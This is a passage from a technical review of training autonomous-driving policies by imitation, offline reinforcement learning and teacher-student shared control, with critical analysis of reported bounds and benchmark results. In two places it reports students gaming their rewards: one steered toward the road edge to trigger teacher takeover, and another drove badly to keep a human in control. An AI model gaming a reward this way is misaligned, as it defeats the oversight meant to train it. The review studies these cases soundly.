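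Much of the table is consistent with this. As the noise in a single driver rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to purely random driving, collisions with staged hazards rise from 30.6 to 74.2 per cent, and route completion is much higher at the noisy end. Collisions also rise with each addition of random driving to the mixture of the 0.2 and 0.4 drivers, and a share of one twelfth is enough to double them.

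The best mixture, which combined data with noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4, gave a collision rate of 28.1 per cent. The rate should have fallen between the 45.0 and 69.4 per cent that the two levels gave separately, but it was lower than even the rate for the least noisy driver. Adding that driver's data to the mixture should have made the policy more cautious, but collisions rose to 51.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the best data combine nearly good driving with errors from which the car can recover. That may be true, but the mixture of all three noise levels contains both and did much worse.

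Chance could explain these exceptions. Noguchi and Yamamoto give no error bars and do not state how many seeds they used, either in the paper or its supplement. If the 20 staged scenes are treated as independent, the difference between 28.1 and 51.2 per cent has a standard error of about 15 points, before any variation from retraining. Testing every policy on the same scenes probably reduces this somewhat, but the best of 21 datasets will look better than it is. The general trend is more believable than the ranking of any one mixture because it rests on many datasets.

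The paper reports identical results for the half-random dataset in the main comparison and in the comparison of mixtures, although the stated weights of the cloning term differ. One of the stated weights is probably wrong. A direct test of the explanation, which the paper does not include, would compare the critic's values for stopping and for going straight in the same scenes after training on each dataset.

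### Recorded human driving, and when cloning is enough

Guillen-Perez compared cloning with CQL, using the same type of network for both and training them on the same recordings of ordinary human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The policy received the positions of nearby road users and lanes, and the reward favoured progress along the route and penalised short times to collision and rough movements. He tested the policies in closed loop on 1,000 scenarios that were not in the training data.

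| Method | Success | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simplest network | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, best network | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Guillen-Perez concludes that CQL learned to recover from small errors. The improvement is large, but its cause is less certain. The policy's input includes a route made of points from the human driver's own future path, so the human in the recordings is always on it. The penalty for straying from the route must therefore be close to zero throughout the training data, and the critic has almost no examples of a drifting car to learn from. Simchowitz and colleagues' result that a smooth policy can fail badly without recovery data also applies to offline reinforcement learning.

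The cloning baseline was also weak. In at least half of its test drives, the car did not succeed, collide or leave the road, and in one example it drove in circles. A baseline trained with recovery data like that constructed by Bansal and colleagues would have been a harder test. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, although a 37-point difference in success is unlikely to come from the seed alone.

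*AD4RL*, by contrast, reports a higher average for ordinary cloning than for CQL on all six types of data that the three tasks share. On the recordings of real highway drivers, cloning scored 1202, the lowest of the seven methods, but CQL scored only 1261, and the margin on each score was well over 100 points. The two benchmarks differ in their rewards, inputs and networks, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Neither result supports a general claim that CQL beats cloning on human data.

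Cloning is enough when the recorded driver is good and the recordings cover what the car will meet. On the *AD4RL* highway task, cloning scored 1566 with the fully trained driver's data, and the best offline method scored 1563. In the cut-in task, cloning came within 26 points of the best method. In the lane-reduction task, it scored only 968 even with good data, compared with 1267 for BCQ, though BCQ's score had a margin of ±240 points. With medium data in that task, cloning dropped to 311, while IQL reached 1319. Rewards are most useful with data like this, which contains good actions but not consistently enough for a cloned policy to drive well.

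The reward must also cover everything that matters in driving. Noguchi and Yamamoto left comfort out of theirs, and longitudinal jerk, which measures how abruptly the car speeds up and brakes, rose from 0.45 m/s³ for the cloned network to 0.75 m/s³ for their main policy. Human demonstrations reflect some of these preferences without anyone specifying them.

Cloning also has fewer settings to get wrong. In the Toyota experiments, halving the penalty for a collision from 10 points to 5 raised the rate of collisions with staged hazards from 28.1 to 46.2 per cent, and doubling it to 20 also raised the rate, to 37.2 per cent. The recordings don't show in advance which value is right. Liu and colleagues tuned their methods by driving in the simulator, but Fu and colleagues warn that results obtained this way are too optimistic for a system that must learn offline. Fu's group set aside separate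 tasks for tuning, which is a fairer test, but an engineer with only recordings has no such tasks.

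## Reinforcement learning with an imperfect teacher that can take control

Unlike an offline learner, a learner in a simulator can try actions that are missing from the recorded demonstrations. In shared control, a teacher can take over from the learner, called the student in this literature, when such an attempt is likely to go wrong. This protects the student, but a poor teacher may also take over when the student was about to do something sensible.

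Each step of training works like this:

1. The student and the teacher each propose an action for the current situation.
2. A takeover rule compares the two and selects one of them.
3. The simulator carries out the selected action and returns the next situation and, in some methods, a reward.
4. The training algorithm stores the step and updates the student.

During training the car therefore follows a mixed policy, partly the student's and partly the teacher's. Afterwards the student drives alone.

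A student that earns reward while the teacher drives has an incentive to make the teacher take over. Peng and colleagues' method, EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), normally allows about 20 steps of teacher control per drive and penalises the student for exceeding that. When they removed this limit in MetaDrive, the student learned to head straight for the edge of the road, where the teacher would take control. When tested without the teacher, it never reached its destination.

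### Taking over when the actions differ

EGPO's teacher is a trained policy that assigns a probability density to every possible action. The student's action goes ahead if the teacher's density for it is at least η, and otherwise the teacher takes control.

Suppose the teacher would steer straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the student proposes 0.3. For steering alone, the teacher's density at 0.3 is about 0.04, so with η = 0.05 the teacher takes over. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the density would be about 0.65 and the student would keep control. The road and the danger are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the rule measures how unusual an action would be for this teacher, which is only an indirect sign of risk.

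Peng and colleagues give an upper limit on the danger during training. Let f be the highest probability, in any situation, that the teacher's next action is unsafe. Let K be the largest area of the action space that the teacher would accept in any situation, and let γ be the discount factor. Then

expected unsafe steps ≤ f/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

with later steps counting for less. If f = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is 12. The teacher driving alone would have at most 0.1. The formula shows that a safer teacher makes training safer, but it permits far more danger than the teacher's own driving involves. The proof also assumes that the student's probability density never exceeds 1, which is false for a student that steers precisely.

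In practice, EGPO did much better than this limit. With the full-strength teacher, the student reached its destination in 85 per cent of test drives, compared with 86 per cent for the teacher, and its average crash cost was 0.56, compared with the teacher's 1.26. When the task's reward was set to zero, so that the student learned only from takeovers and demonstrations, it still succeeded in 79 per cent of drives.

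The two weaker teachers succeeded in 60 and 30 per cent of test drives. As the teacher got worse, crashes during training became more frequent and the student's final return fell. Peng and colleagues suspect that a half-trained teacher takes over at chaotic moments and confuses the student's exploration.

### Taking over when the student's action is clearly worse

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a slow car to show the problem with comparing the student's actions to the teacher's. The student tries to overtake the car, but an overly cautious teacher usually stays behind it. Pulling out is an unlikely action for this teacher, so under a rule like EGPO's, the teacher takes over every time the student tries it. The student never completes an overtake, so the training data contain no evidence that overtaking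 is worthwhile.

Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected returns instead. Let Q(s, a) be the Q-value of action a if the teacher drives afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of the situation if the teacher drives from the start. The teacher takes over if

V(s) − E[Q(s, a)] > m

where E is an average over the student's possible actions and m is a margin. In the experiments, m was 1.2.

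Suppose that following the slow car is worth 50 points to the teacher. If the student pulls out into a clear lane and the teacher would then finish the pass, pulling out might be worth 55, so the student keeps control. If the timid teacher would instead drop back behind the slow car, pulling out might be worth 49.5, which is still within the margin. The student can therefore keep making small departures and complete an overtake that the teacher would have abandoned. If another car is alongside, pulling out might be worth only 30, so the teacher takes over.

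Xue and colleagues prove a bound for each rule. Their version of the action rule differs slightly from EGPO's. The teacher takes over if the student's log-probability for the teacher's actions, averaged over those actions, falls below a threshold c. The return of the mixed policy then satisfies

|return(mixed) − return(teacher)| ≤ √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √(H − c) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, a measure of how random its actions are. β is the takeover rate, weighted toward situations where the two policies differ more. The bound prevents the mixed policy from being much worse or much better than the teacher.

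The theorem supports the argument about the slow car less than it seems to, and the slow car is itself a better argument against the action rule. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 times R_max, while the right-hand side of the bound contains a factor of 10,000. The bound therefore has no effect unless the remaining terms multiply to less than about 0.01. The sign of H also appears to be wrong, because the proof treats entropy as the average log-probability of the teacher's own actions, when it is minus that average.

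For the value rule, the bound has a floor and no ceiling:

return(mixed) ≥ return(teacher) − m/(1 − γ)

At each step, either the teacher drives and nothing is lost, or the student drives and its action loses at most m. The discounted losses therefore add up to at most m/(1 − γ). The main text multiplies this bound by 1 − β, but the appendix restates the theorem without that factor, which is the safer form.

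With m = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee permits a loss of 120 points. A drive that earned one point per step would have a discounted return of at most 100, so the guarantee would be vacuous there. Its dependence on γ is still 100 times tighter than that of the bound for the action rule.

A related result gives an upper bound on the number of crashes, but the bound rises as the mixed policy earns more reward than the teacher. The rule uses a single score that combines progress and crashes, so faster driving can offset extra risk. The designer has to account for this tradeoff when choosing the crash penalty.

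All these bounds concern the mixed policy, but the student must drive alone at test time. Xue and colleagues show that the situations the student meets alone can differ from those in training by at most βγ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the two policies. At γ = 0.99, cutting β from 1 to 0.05 reduces that multiplier from 99 to about 5. Good driving in training is therefore more likely to carry over to the test when takeovers are rare.

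### What the value rule needs

TS2C needs a reward and a usable estimate of the teacher's Q-values. To get the estimate, TS2C first has the teacher drive for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, and trains ten networks to predict the teacher's returns. The noise matters because the networks have to evaluate actions that the teacher would not normally take.

The networks may still know very little about overtaking if the noisy teacher rarely ended up in the other lane. TS2C therefore makes the teacher take over whenever the ten networks disagree strongly. This is sensible when the unfamiliar action is dangerous, but it could bring back the original problem when the action is a good overtake. Changing the disagreement threshold made little difference in the MetaDrive tests, so the problem does not seem to have recurred often.

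The reward also has to reflect what the designer wants from the student. If it counted only crashes and ignored speed, following the slow car would score as well as overtaking it, so the student would have no incentive to overtake even though the value rule would allow it.

### Teachers of high, medium and low skill

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in MetaDrive, again with 100 training scenes and 50 test scenes. They saved a teacher at three stages of ordinary reinforcement learning to get teachers of high, medium and low skill. They trained students with each teacher, using TS2C, EGPO and an older method called Importance Advising, in which the teacher takes over when its own possible actions differ greatly in value. Every method ran with four random seeds.

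TS2C's students reached similar test returns with all three teachers within 200,000 training steps, and they outperformed their imperfect teachers. With the medium and low teachers, the other two methods did much worse, and the teacher's performance seemed to limit theirs. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training. The paper shows these results as curves, so the exact differences are hard to state.

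Xue and colleagues chose TS2C's thresholds to keep the average takeover rate below 5 per cent, while EGPO's rate stayed high. Even with the low-skill teacher, TS2C learned faster and more safely than reinforcement learning without a teacher. The few takeovers therefore seem to have helped, perhaps because even a poor driver can tell when the car is about to hit a wall.

The best evidence for the value rule comes from a smaller test that replaced it with an action-based rule and left the rest of TS2C unchanged. With that rule, the student did badly. The main comparison between EGPO and TS2C could not show on its own that the value rule was responsible, because the two methods differ in several ways, including how they learn from the teacher's actions.

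In another test, Xue and colleagues varied the teacher's type instead of its skill, using teachers trained by two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and by behavioural cloning. EGPO performed very poorly with the SAC teacher, which they attribute to that teacher's less random actions. The SAC teacher concentrated its probability density on a few actions, so it rejected most of the student's. TS2C doesn't use these densities and worked with all three teachers. Engineers using EGPO therefore have to consider how consistent the teacher is as well as how well it drives.

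The action rule is not always worse. In a simple pendulum task with a single control, EGPO did best. Xue and colleagues explain that the teacher's actions there were already close to optimal, so staying near them did no harm.

*RLfOLD* (2024), by Coelho and colleagues, is a related method for CARLA that also collects demonstrations during training, so that they match the situations the student currently reaches. Its policy network has two settings for the spread of its actions, one for exploration and one for imitation, and the teacher guides exploration when the student is uncertain. The NoCrash results compare RLfOLD with other learning methods, so they do not show how well it works with a worse teacher.

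### Replacing a trained teacher with a person

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, apply a value rule to imitation. Their method, AdapMen, gives the teacher control when its Q-value for its own action exceeds its Q-value for the student's action by more than a threshold p. The algorithm stores only the steps on which the teacher drove, and the student learns by cloning the teacher's actions on those steps. The student receives no reward, although the takeover rule depends on the teacher's Q-values.

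For a drive of T steps, with at most one point at stake per step, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

pT + δεT²

Here ε is the student's error rate in the stored situations, and δ is the share of steps on which the teacher takes over. If p is 0, the teacher drives all the time, so δ is 1 and the formula becomes the quadratic bound for ordinary cloning. That bound was 40 in the earlier example with T = 200 and ε = 0.001. If raising the threshold p to 0.01 reduced takeovers to 5 per cent of steps, both terms would be 2 and the bound would fall to 4. AdapMen adjusts p during training to keep the two terms roughly equal.

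The formula measures the student against the teacher, so it doesn't protect against a teacher who drives badly. If the student can copy only the timid driver's recordings, it will learn to stay behind the slow car.

In MetaDrive, Liu and colleagues first used a trained policy as the teacher. They either took its Q-values from its training or estimated them offline from only five recorded drives. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with standard deviations.

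| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| AdapMen, Q-values from the teacher's training | 497 ± 13 |
| AdapMen, Q-values estimated from five drives | 397 ± 17 |
| Behavioural cloning | 376 ± 5 |
| DAgger | 366 ± 7 |

Using estimated values lowers the return by about 20 per cent and cuts AdapMen's lead over cloning from 120 points to about 20, a loss that Liu and colleagues describe as small. The method still works with a rough value estimate, but most of its advantage over cloning depends on a good one.

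Without a value estimate, AdapMen can use the difference between the two policies' actions, multiplied by the number of steps left. This product is an upper limit on the value lost, and in MetaDrive it worked about as well as the Q-values. But the teacher in that test was strong. With a timid teacher, a rule based on action differences would block the overtake again.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the trained teacher with a person, and every method did worse. Behavioural cloning lost 75 per cent of its performance, while AdapMen lost relatively little and did best. They also tested human-gated DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over and the student clones what the person does. Although the person tried hard to correct the student, this method was only slightly better than behavioural cloning, and it used more of the person's actions than AdapMen did. They conclude that people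 are unreliable at choosing when to take over and that an objective rule is better.

People seem to be hard to clone because they act inconsistently, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and probably not because they drive badly. In a small trial by Peng and colleagues on a single MetaDrive map, a person driving alone succeeded in 95 per cent of 20 drives, but a policy cloned from 15,000 steps of human driving never succeeded. The small amount of data must also have hurt the cloned policy. When a person supervised EGPO instead, the student succeeded in 90 per cent of its tests after the same number of steps, of which the person drove only a small part.

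Many experiments avoid the expense of human teachers by simulating them. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used a trained MetaDrive policy that succeeded in about 80 per cent of drives and crashed in about 10 per cent. Much as in EGPO, it took over whenever its probability density for the student's action fell below 0.05. This policy fails far more often than the real people in these experiments, but it applies the same takeover rule every time and never gets tired or distracted. Good results with it are therefore weak evidence about human teachers.

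### Learning from takeovers without a reward

If nobody can write a good reward, the takeovers themselves can provide the training signal. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do this by giving actions artificial Q-values. When a person takes over, the person's action gets a target of +1 and the student's rejected action gets −1. For all recorded steps, including those without a takeover, training also moves the Q-value towards

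γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over all actions a′ there. This is the usual reinforcement learning target with the reward left out. It spreads the values from the few steps with takeovers to the many steps without them. The student then learns to choose actions with high values.

Peng and colleagues tried a simpler reward of +1 whenever the person drives, but the student learned nothing useful. It could collect the reward by driving badly enough to keep the person in control. EGPO's limit on takeovers prevents the same behavior.

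Researchers tested proxy value propagation (PVP) with real people in MetaDrive and CARLA. In MetaDrive, the person driving alone succeeded in 97 per cent of drives. Intervention Weighted Regression is another method that clones people's corrections.

| Method | Human-driven steps, MetaDrive | Success, MetaDrive | Success, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | 7% | 20% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 39,000 | 5% | 47% |
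| Intervention Weighted Regression | 35,800 | 47% | 60% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 86% | 73% |

The MetaDrive results agree with the human test of AdapMen, since human-gated DAgger again did no better than cloning. In CARLA it did more than twice as well as cloning, so its failure in MetaDrive doesn't apply to all driving. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiments with PVP but seem to have run the two intermediate methods only once. They also report the score of each student's best saved version, which probably inflates all the scores. PVP's lead in MetaDrive is too large for this to explain, but its 13-point lead over Intervention Weighted Regression in CARLA is less certain.

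When PVP did not spread the values to other steps, it succeeded in only 22 per cent of MetaDrive drives. Adding the simulator's reward to the full method lowered its success rate to 76 per cent, in what appears to be a single run. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want from a driver.

PVP has no way to correct for a teacher's bad habits. If a timid person takes over each time the student tries to overtake, PVP assigns +1 to following the slow car and −1 to pulling out, and there is no reward signal to correct the error. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes good demonstrations and report that suboptimal human behaviour damages learning. They suggest adding a penalty for events such as crashes, which would discourage dangerous demonstrations but not timid ones, because timid driving causes no crashes.

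The version of PVP for mobile robots also assigns high values to the person's actions, but adds a cloning term that pulls the student's policy towards those actions. With the simulated human in MetaDrive, it needed less teacher control than the original PVP. That test used only one level of teacher skill, so it doesn't show how well the method works as the teacher gets worse. The cloning term should make the student copy the teacher's bad habits more directly.

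Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to learn more from each takeover. Their system predicts where the car will go if the student keeps repeating its current action and shows this path to the person. If the path leads to a crash, the person can take over before the car is in danger.

Early takeovers create a gap in the data, however, because the car never reaches the dangerous situations. Cai and colleagues fill it with the predicted ones. They assume that the person would prefer the same correction over the student's action in each of the next L predicted situations. For each one, the training loss is

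−log σ(b · [log π(a_person | s) − log π(a_student | s)])

where s is the predicted situation, π is the student's policy, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b is a positive constant. The loss falls as the student makes the person's action more likely relative to its own. A cloning loss on the person's actual driving is added to it.

A small L leaves out the most dangerous situations, while a large L applies the person's correction to situations where it is wrong. Suppose the student is heading for a traffic cone 20 m away and the person steers gently to the left. The same steering is still right at 15 m, but at 3 m it would be too late and the car should brake hard. Cai and colleagues' bound on the gap between the student and the person reflects this trade-off, with one term for the mismatch between the predicted situations and those the student meets,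 another for wrong preferences, and a third for imperfect training.

In experiments with both trained policies and real people as teachers, the method learned faster than PVP. That comparison does not test the effect of teacher quality, and the bound measures only how closely the student matches the person. A mistaken takeover could do more harm here than in PVP, because the algorithm copies the mistake to L further situations. If a timid person steers back behind the slow car once, the student receives the same bad advice for every step of the overtake it was about to make.

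## Training beyond the human demonstrations

A human supervisor can show the learner what to do in the situations it reaches during training, but recorded human driving contains only one path for each scene, whether driven well or badly. Some recent methods add other training signals to that path, and others stop using it as a target. How much these methods can gain depends on how flawed the recorded driving is and how much of the learner's error comes from copying it poorly.

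### How well the recorded drivers score

A tester can score human drivers by replaying their recorded paths through a benchmark as if a policy had produced them. *DriveZero* (He, Hu et al., 2026) reports these scores for three sets of nuPlan scenes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| nuPlan test set | Other traffic repeats its recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 80.32 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 68.80 |
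| Test14-random | 94.03 | 75.86 |

The right-hand column is a poor measure of human driving. Once the other vehicles follow a car-following formula, they leave the positions where the human met them. A person would adjust, but the replayed car keeps to its recorded path and probably drives into some of them. The replay's score also depends on the set-up, since *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.02 on Val14 instead of 80.32. A policy that scores above 80 in this mode has beaten a recording that cannot react, which is much easier than beating the human driver.

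The other column is fairer because every car is where the human saw it. Points lost there could reflect real faults, such as speeding or rough braking, but the published totals don't show which faults.

NAVSIM is more informative. The first version of its score is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The human drivers score 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC) and keeping enough time to a possible collision (TTC), 99.9 for comfort (C) and 87.5 for progress (EP), which gives an overall score of 94.8. Nearly all the lost points come from progress. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, found the same pattern in the training scenes. Of the 45,413 human paths that scored below 95, all but 160 lost points in the weighted part of the score only because of progress.

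A low progress score can be a sign of bad driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. But a driver who slows down for a child on the pavement loses the same points if the child never steps out, so someone has to look at the scene to decide whether the slowness was a fault.

NAVSIM's second version adds penalties for running red lights and driving in the wrong direction, and it also scores lane keeping and the agreement between successive plans. More rules produce more false alarms, for example when a driver briefly crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped lorry. To filter these out, the metric gives the planner full marks on any criterion that the human's path fails in the same scene. This removes penalties caused by a rigid rule or a faulty map, but it also removes deserved penalties where the human drove badly.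 Rao and colleagues used a corrected version of the evaluation program that recalculates the total after filtering, so scores from the uncorrected program may not be comparable with theirs.

### Adding a reward to imitation

BC-SAC (Lu et al., 2022) alternates between cloning human driving and reinforcement learning with a safety reward. Cloning teaches the policy ordinary driving, and the reward teaches it to avoid collisions, which human recordings rarely contain. Lu and colleagues reported over 38 per cent fewer failures in the most challenging scenarios than with imitation alone.

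*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a driving policy built on a language model. One adapted copy of the model uses camera images to choose a driving decision in words, with seven options for speed and six for the path. Another copy turns that decision into a planned path. Both first learn by imitation from Bench2Drive's recordings, in which the expert is a trained policy, Think2Drive, rather than a person. Reinforcement learning in CARLA then changes only how the first copy chooses. Trial and error over at most 42 combinations is much more efficient than over all possible steering and acceleration values.

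The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign, leaving the road or straying more than 30 m from the route. Any of these failures ends the drive.

| Size of language model | Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Imitation | 75.85 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Imitation, then reward | 78.04 | 55.09% |
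| 3 billion parameters | Imitation | 75.78 | 50.71% |
| 3 billion parameters | Imitation, then reward | 80.59 | 58.26% |

The average distance between the predicted and recorded paths stayed at 0.69 m for the small model and 0.66 m for the large one, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement.

The reward helped only within narrow limits. Fu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the decisions learned by imitation. Without this penalty, the small model's success rate fell to 46.73 per cent, below that of imitation alone. One training pass gave a worse policy than imitation, two gave the best result, and further passes lowered the success rate to 45.12 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the model forgetting what it had learned earlier.

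The paper compared these settings on Bench2Drive itself and reported the best one. The small model's gain of 5.8 points is about 13 routes out of 220, and the paper gives no results from repeated training. A real benefit is still likely because both models improved, but its size is uncertain. TransFuser v6 has a driving score of 95 on the same benchmark and learns only by imitation, so rewards are clearly not the only way to a high score. However, it uses more sensors and a different expert, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary.

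### Several good paths for each scene

Rao and colleagues kept the human's path as a starting point and searched for better ones near it. Before training, their program bends the recorded path smoothly. If the human's position at sample t is e(t), the new position is

x(t) = e(t) + b(r)·u, where b(r) = 6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³

Here u is the shift at the end of the path, and r runs from 0 at the first sample to 1 at the last. Since b(0) = 0, b(0.5) = 0.5 and b(1) = 1, a path with u = 2 m to the left starts where the human's path did, is 1 m to the left of it halfway and ends 2 m to the left. A forward shift makes the car drive faster, since it travels farther in the same four seconds.

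The program simulated each new path against the recorded traffic and calculated its NAVSIM score. About 49 per cent of the paths scored 100 and 34 per cent scored 0. For each scene, the program kept up to 32 clearly different paths that scored at least 95, had full marks for safety, comfort and direction, and stayed within physical limits. This produced 2.61 million paths for about 96,000 scenes. In 55 per cent of those scenes, at least one of the kept paths scored higher than the human's.

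This method can correct a hesitant driver's speed, but it has trouble with a driver who never overtakes. The sideways shift it adds only grows along the path, so it can turn lane following into a lane change but not into a swerve around an obstacle and back. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the search covers a limited range of manoeuvres.

Their planner proposes 64 paths, predicts a score for each and selects the highest-scoring one. When the human's path is the only target, training adjusts only the proposal closest to it. When the alternative paths are also targets, training matches up to eight of them to different proposals, which avoids averaging a pass on the left with a pass on the right. A later refinement stage corrects all 64 proposals. The researchers tested the alternatives in both stages. In the table, regret is the score of the best proposal minus the score of the selected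 one.

| Stage and targets | Selected path | Best of 64 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, human path only | 93.78 | 99.29 | 5.51 |
| Proposals, human path and alternatives | 94.42 | 99.78 | 5.36 |
| Refinement, human path | 93.24 | 96.94 | 3.70 |
| Refinement, alternatives | 94.75 | 99.77 | 5.03 |

In the refinement stage, the alternative targets raised the selected path's score by 1.51 points (95 per cent interval 0.62 to 2.42). The best available path improved by 2.83 points, so the planner captured only about half of the possible gain. It also became worse at picking the best path, as regret, the score gap between the best available path and the selected one, rose by 1.33 points (0.89 to 1.71).

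The refinement comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the alternatives. The version with human targets pulled all 64 proposals towards the same path, which reduced their variety. The version with alternatives limited how far a target could be from its proposal and left unmatched proposals nearly unchanged. Both versions started from a planner that had already learned from the alternatives and scored 94.42, so refinement towards the human's path made that planner worse. The comparison of proposals changes only the targets, so it isolates their effect better. It shows a gain of 0.64 points, reported without an uncertainty interval.

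The intervals also don't include variation from retraining. Each configuration was trained with one seed, and the intervals come from resampling 44 driving logs with the trained networks held fixed.

### Driving without a human target

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy, GigaFlow, without human demonstrations. In self-play, copies of one policy control many cars in the same simulated traffic, each with its own observations and goal. The other drivers improve as the learner does, and there is no expert whose faults it could copy. GigaFlow scored 93.80 on Val14 with reactive traffic.

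The *DriveZero* researchers, at the car maker Xiaomi, also trained a policy by reinforcement learning from a random start. Human recordings supply the starting scenes, some of the traffic and the goals, which are points that the human later reached. The human's path is not a target. The policy, DriveRL, reads exact data about the scene. At each step its reward is

r = h + g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110

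The term h is −1 for a collision and about −2 for leaving the road, depending on speed. Either event ends the drive, and the other terms then no longer count. The term g is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal. The six scores q lie between 0 and 1 and cover lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, two scores of 0.5 cut this part of the reward to a quarter, and a high comfort score can't offset a low score for time to collision.

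With recorded traffic, DriveRL scored higher than a replay of the human driving by 1.6 points on Val14, 4.0 on Test14-hard and 0.5 on Test14-random. With reacting traffic, its lead was 14 to 20 points, probably mostly because the replay cannot react to other vehicles.

DriveRL cannot drive a car that has only cameras, so it serves as the expert for a camera policy, DriveZero. For each recorded moment, DriveRL drives for four seconds in simulation using the exact scene data, and DriveZero learns to predict that path from the camera images. DriveZero proposes 64 paths. Training adjusts the one closest to DriveRL's, and a separate part of the network learns to score them all.

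Three versions of the student, with the same small image network, show what the new expert contributed.

| Source of the target paths | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 93.92 |
| DriveRL | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with additional goals | 94.41 |

Replacing the human with DriveRL made the student slightly worse, another case of a better driver producing a weaker student (DriveRL scores 95.8 on these scenes and the human 94.8). This may be because DriveRL reacts to things the cameras don't show, but the researchers did not test this. The gain came from the additional goals, because DriveRL can demonstrate a left turn in a scene where the recorded human went straight. The differences between students are well under a point and have no error bars, so they are weak evidence for either expert.

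The student never drives during training, so it is exposed to covariate shift. The researchers reduced this by adding 237,000 simulated scenes from Tian and colleagues' SIMSCALE, in which the car is away from the human's path. They tested the full-size student on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The student's main score, which combines route completion with safety and comfort, rose from 39.4 to 46.6.

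### The same network, cloned and trained by trial and error

DriveRL and GigaFlow removed both the human target and cloning, so their results don't show which change mattered more. Canevaro and colleagues kept the human target and changed the learning method. They trained a small network on nuPlan by behavioural cloning and by reinforcement learning, with and without the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate as inputs. The scores are for Val14 with recorded traffic.

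| Training | Without the car's own state | With the car's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

Including the car's own state as an input slightly harmed the cloned policy but improved the policy trained with reinforcement learning by almost 12 points. A cloned policy can use this input to continue whatever the car is already doing. For example, Bansal and colleagues' policy stopped at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down. During reinforcement learning, a policy that does this drives past the sign where the recorded human stops, which lowers its reward.

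The reward measures closeness to the human:

r = 0.7·exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3·exp(−|Δv| / 4)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, κ is how far the human moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in metres per second. If δ equals κ and the speeds differ by 2 m/s, the reward is 0.68, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The drive ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or differs greatly in speed from the human.

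The learner still copies the human, but its reward depends on where it ends up instead of on separate actions. The method reduces the imitation error and barely changes the expert's shortfall. The human replay scores 93.53 on this test, so the gap to the human shrank from about 40 points to 3. If the recorded driver brakes late, the reward still favours late braking unless it ends in a crash. Canevaro and colleagues state that the method depends on the quality of the demonstrations. The penalties do add some information that the human's path lacks. When the researchers stopped ending drives at a collision, the score fell from 90.38 to 80.08.

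The 37-point gain is over a weak form of cloning. Diffusion Planner, a larger network that clones human driving and trains on artificially disturbed examples, scores 89.87 on the same test. With reacting traffic, Diffusion Planner scores 82.80 and DriveMLP scores 86.51. The researchers also adapted the input networks of three published planners to their method, which raised those planners' scores with reacting traffic by 1.3, 3.3 and 5.3 points. These smaller gains better indicate how much the method adds to a well-designed cloned policy.

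DriveMLP is also robust to disturbances at test time. Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the trained policy's steering and acceleration. With strong noise and reactive traffic, DriveMLP stayed above 82 points, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40. The demonstrations were unchanged, so the test doesn't measure robustness to flawed demonstrations.

The researchers could have tested the effect of flawed demonstrations in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. Their expert there was a car-following program that drove 1,000 times, and they discarded roughly a quarter of its drives for ending in a collision or off the road. Training both methods on all 1,000 drives would have shown how well each learns from a poor expert.

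### Where the rewards and scores fall short

DriveRL's reward contains no penalty for running a red light. *DriveZero* lists no red-light component in the nuPlan score either, so a policy could run one without losing points, provided it hit nothing. NAVSIM's second version does score traffic-light compliance, and DriveRL gets 99.6 in the original scenes and 98.1 in the synthetic follow-up scenes, close to PDM-Closed's 99.5 and 98.4. The missing penalty therefore did no visible harm there, though many of those scenes may have no red light to run.

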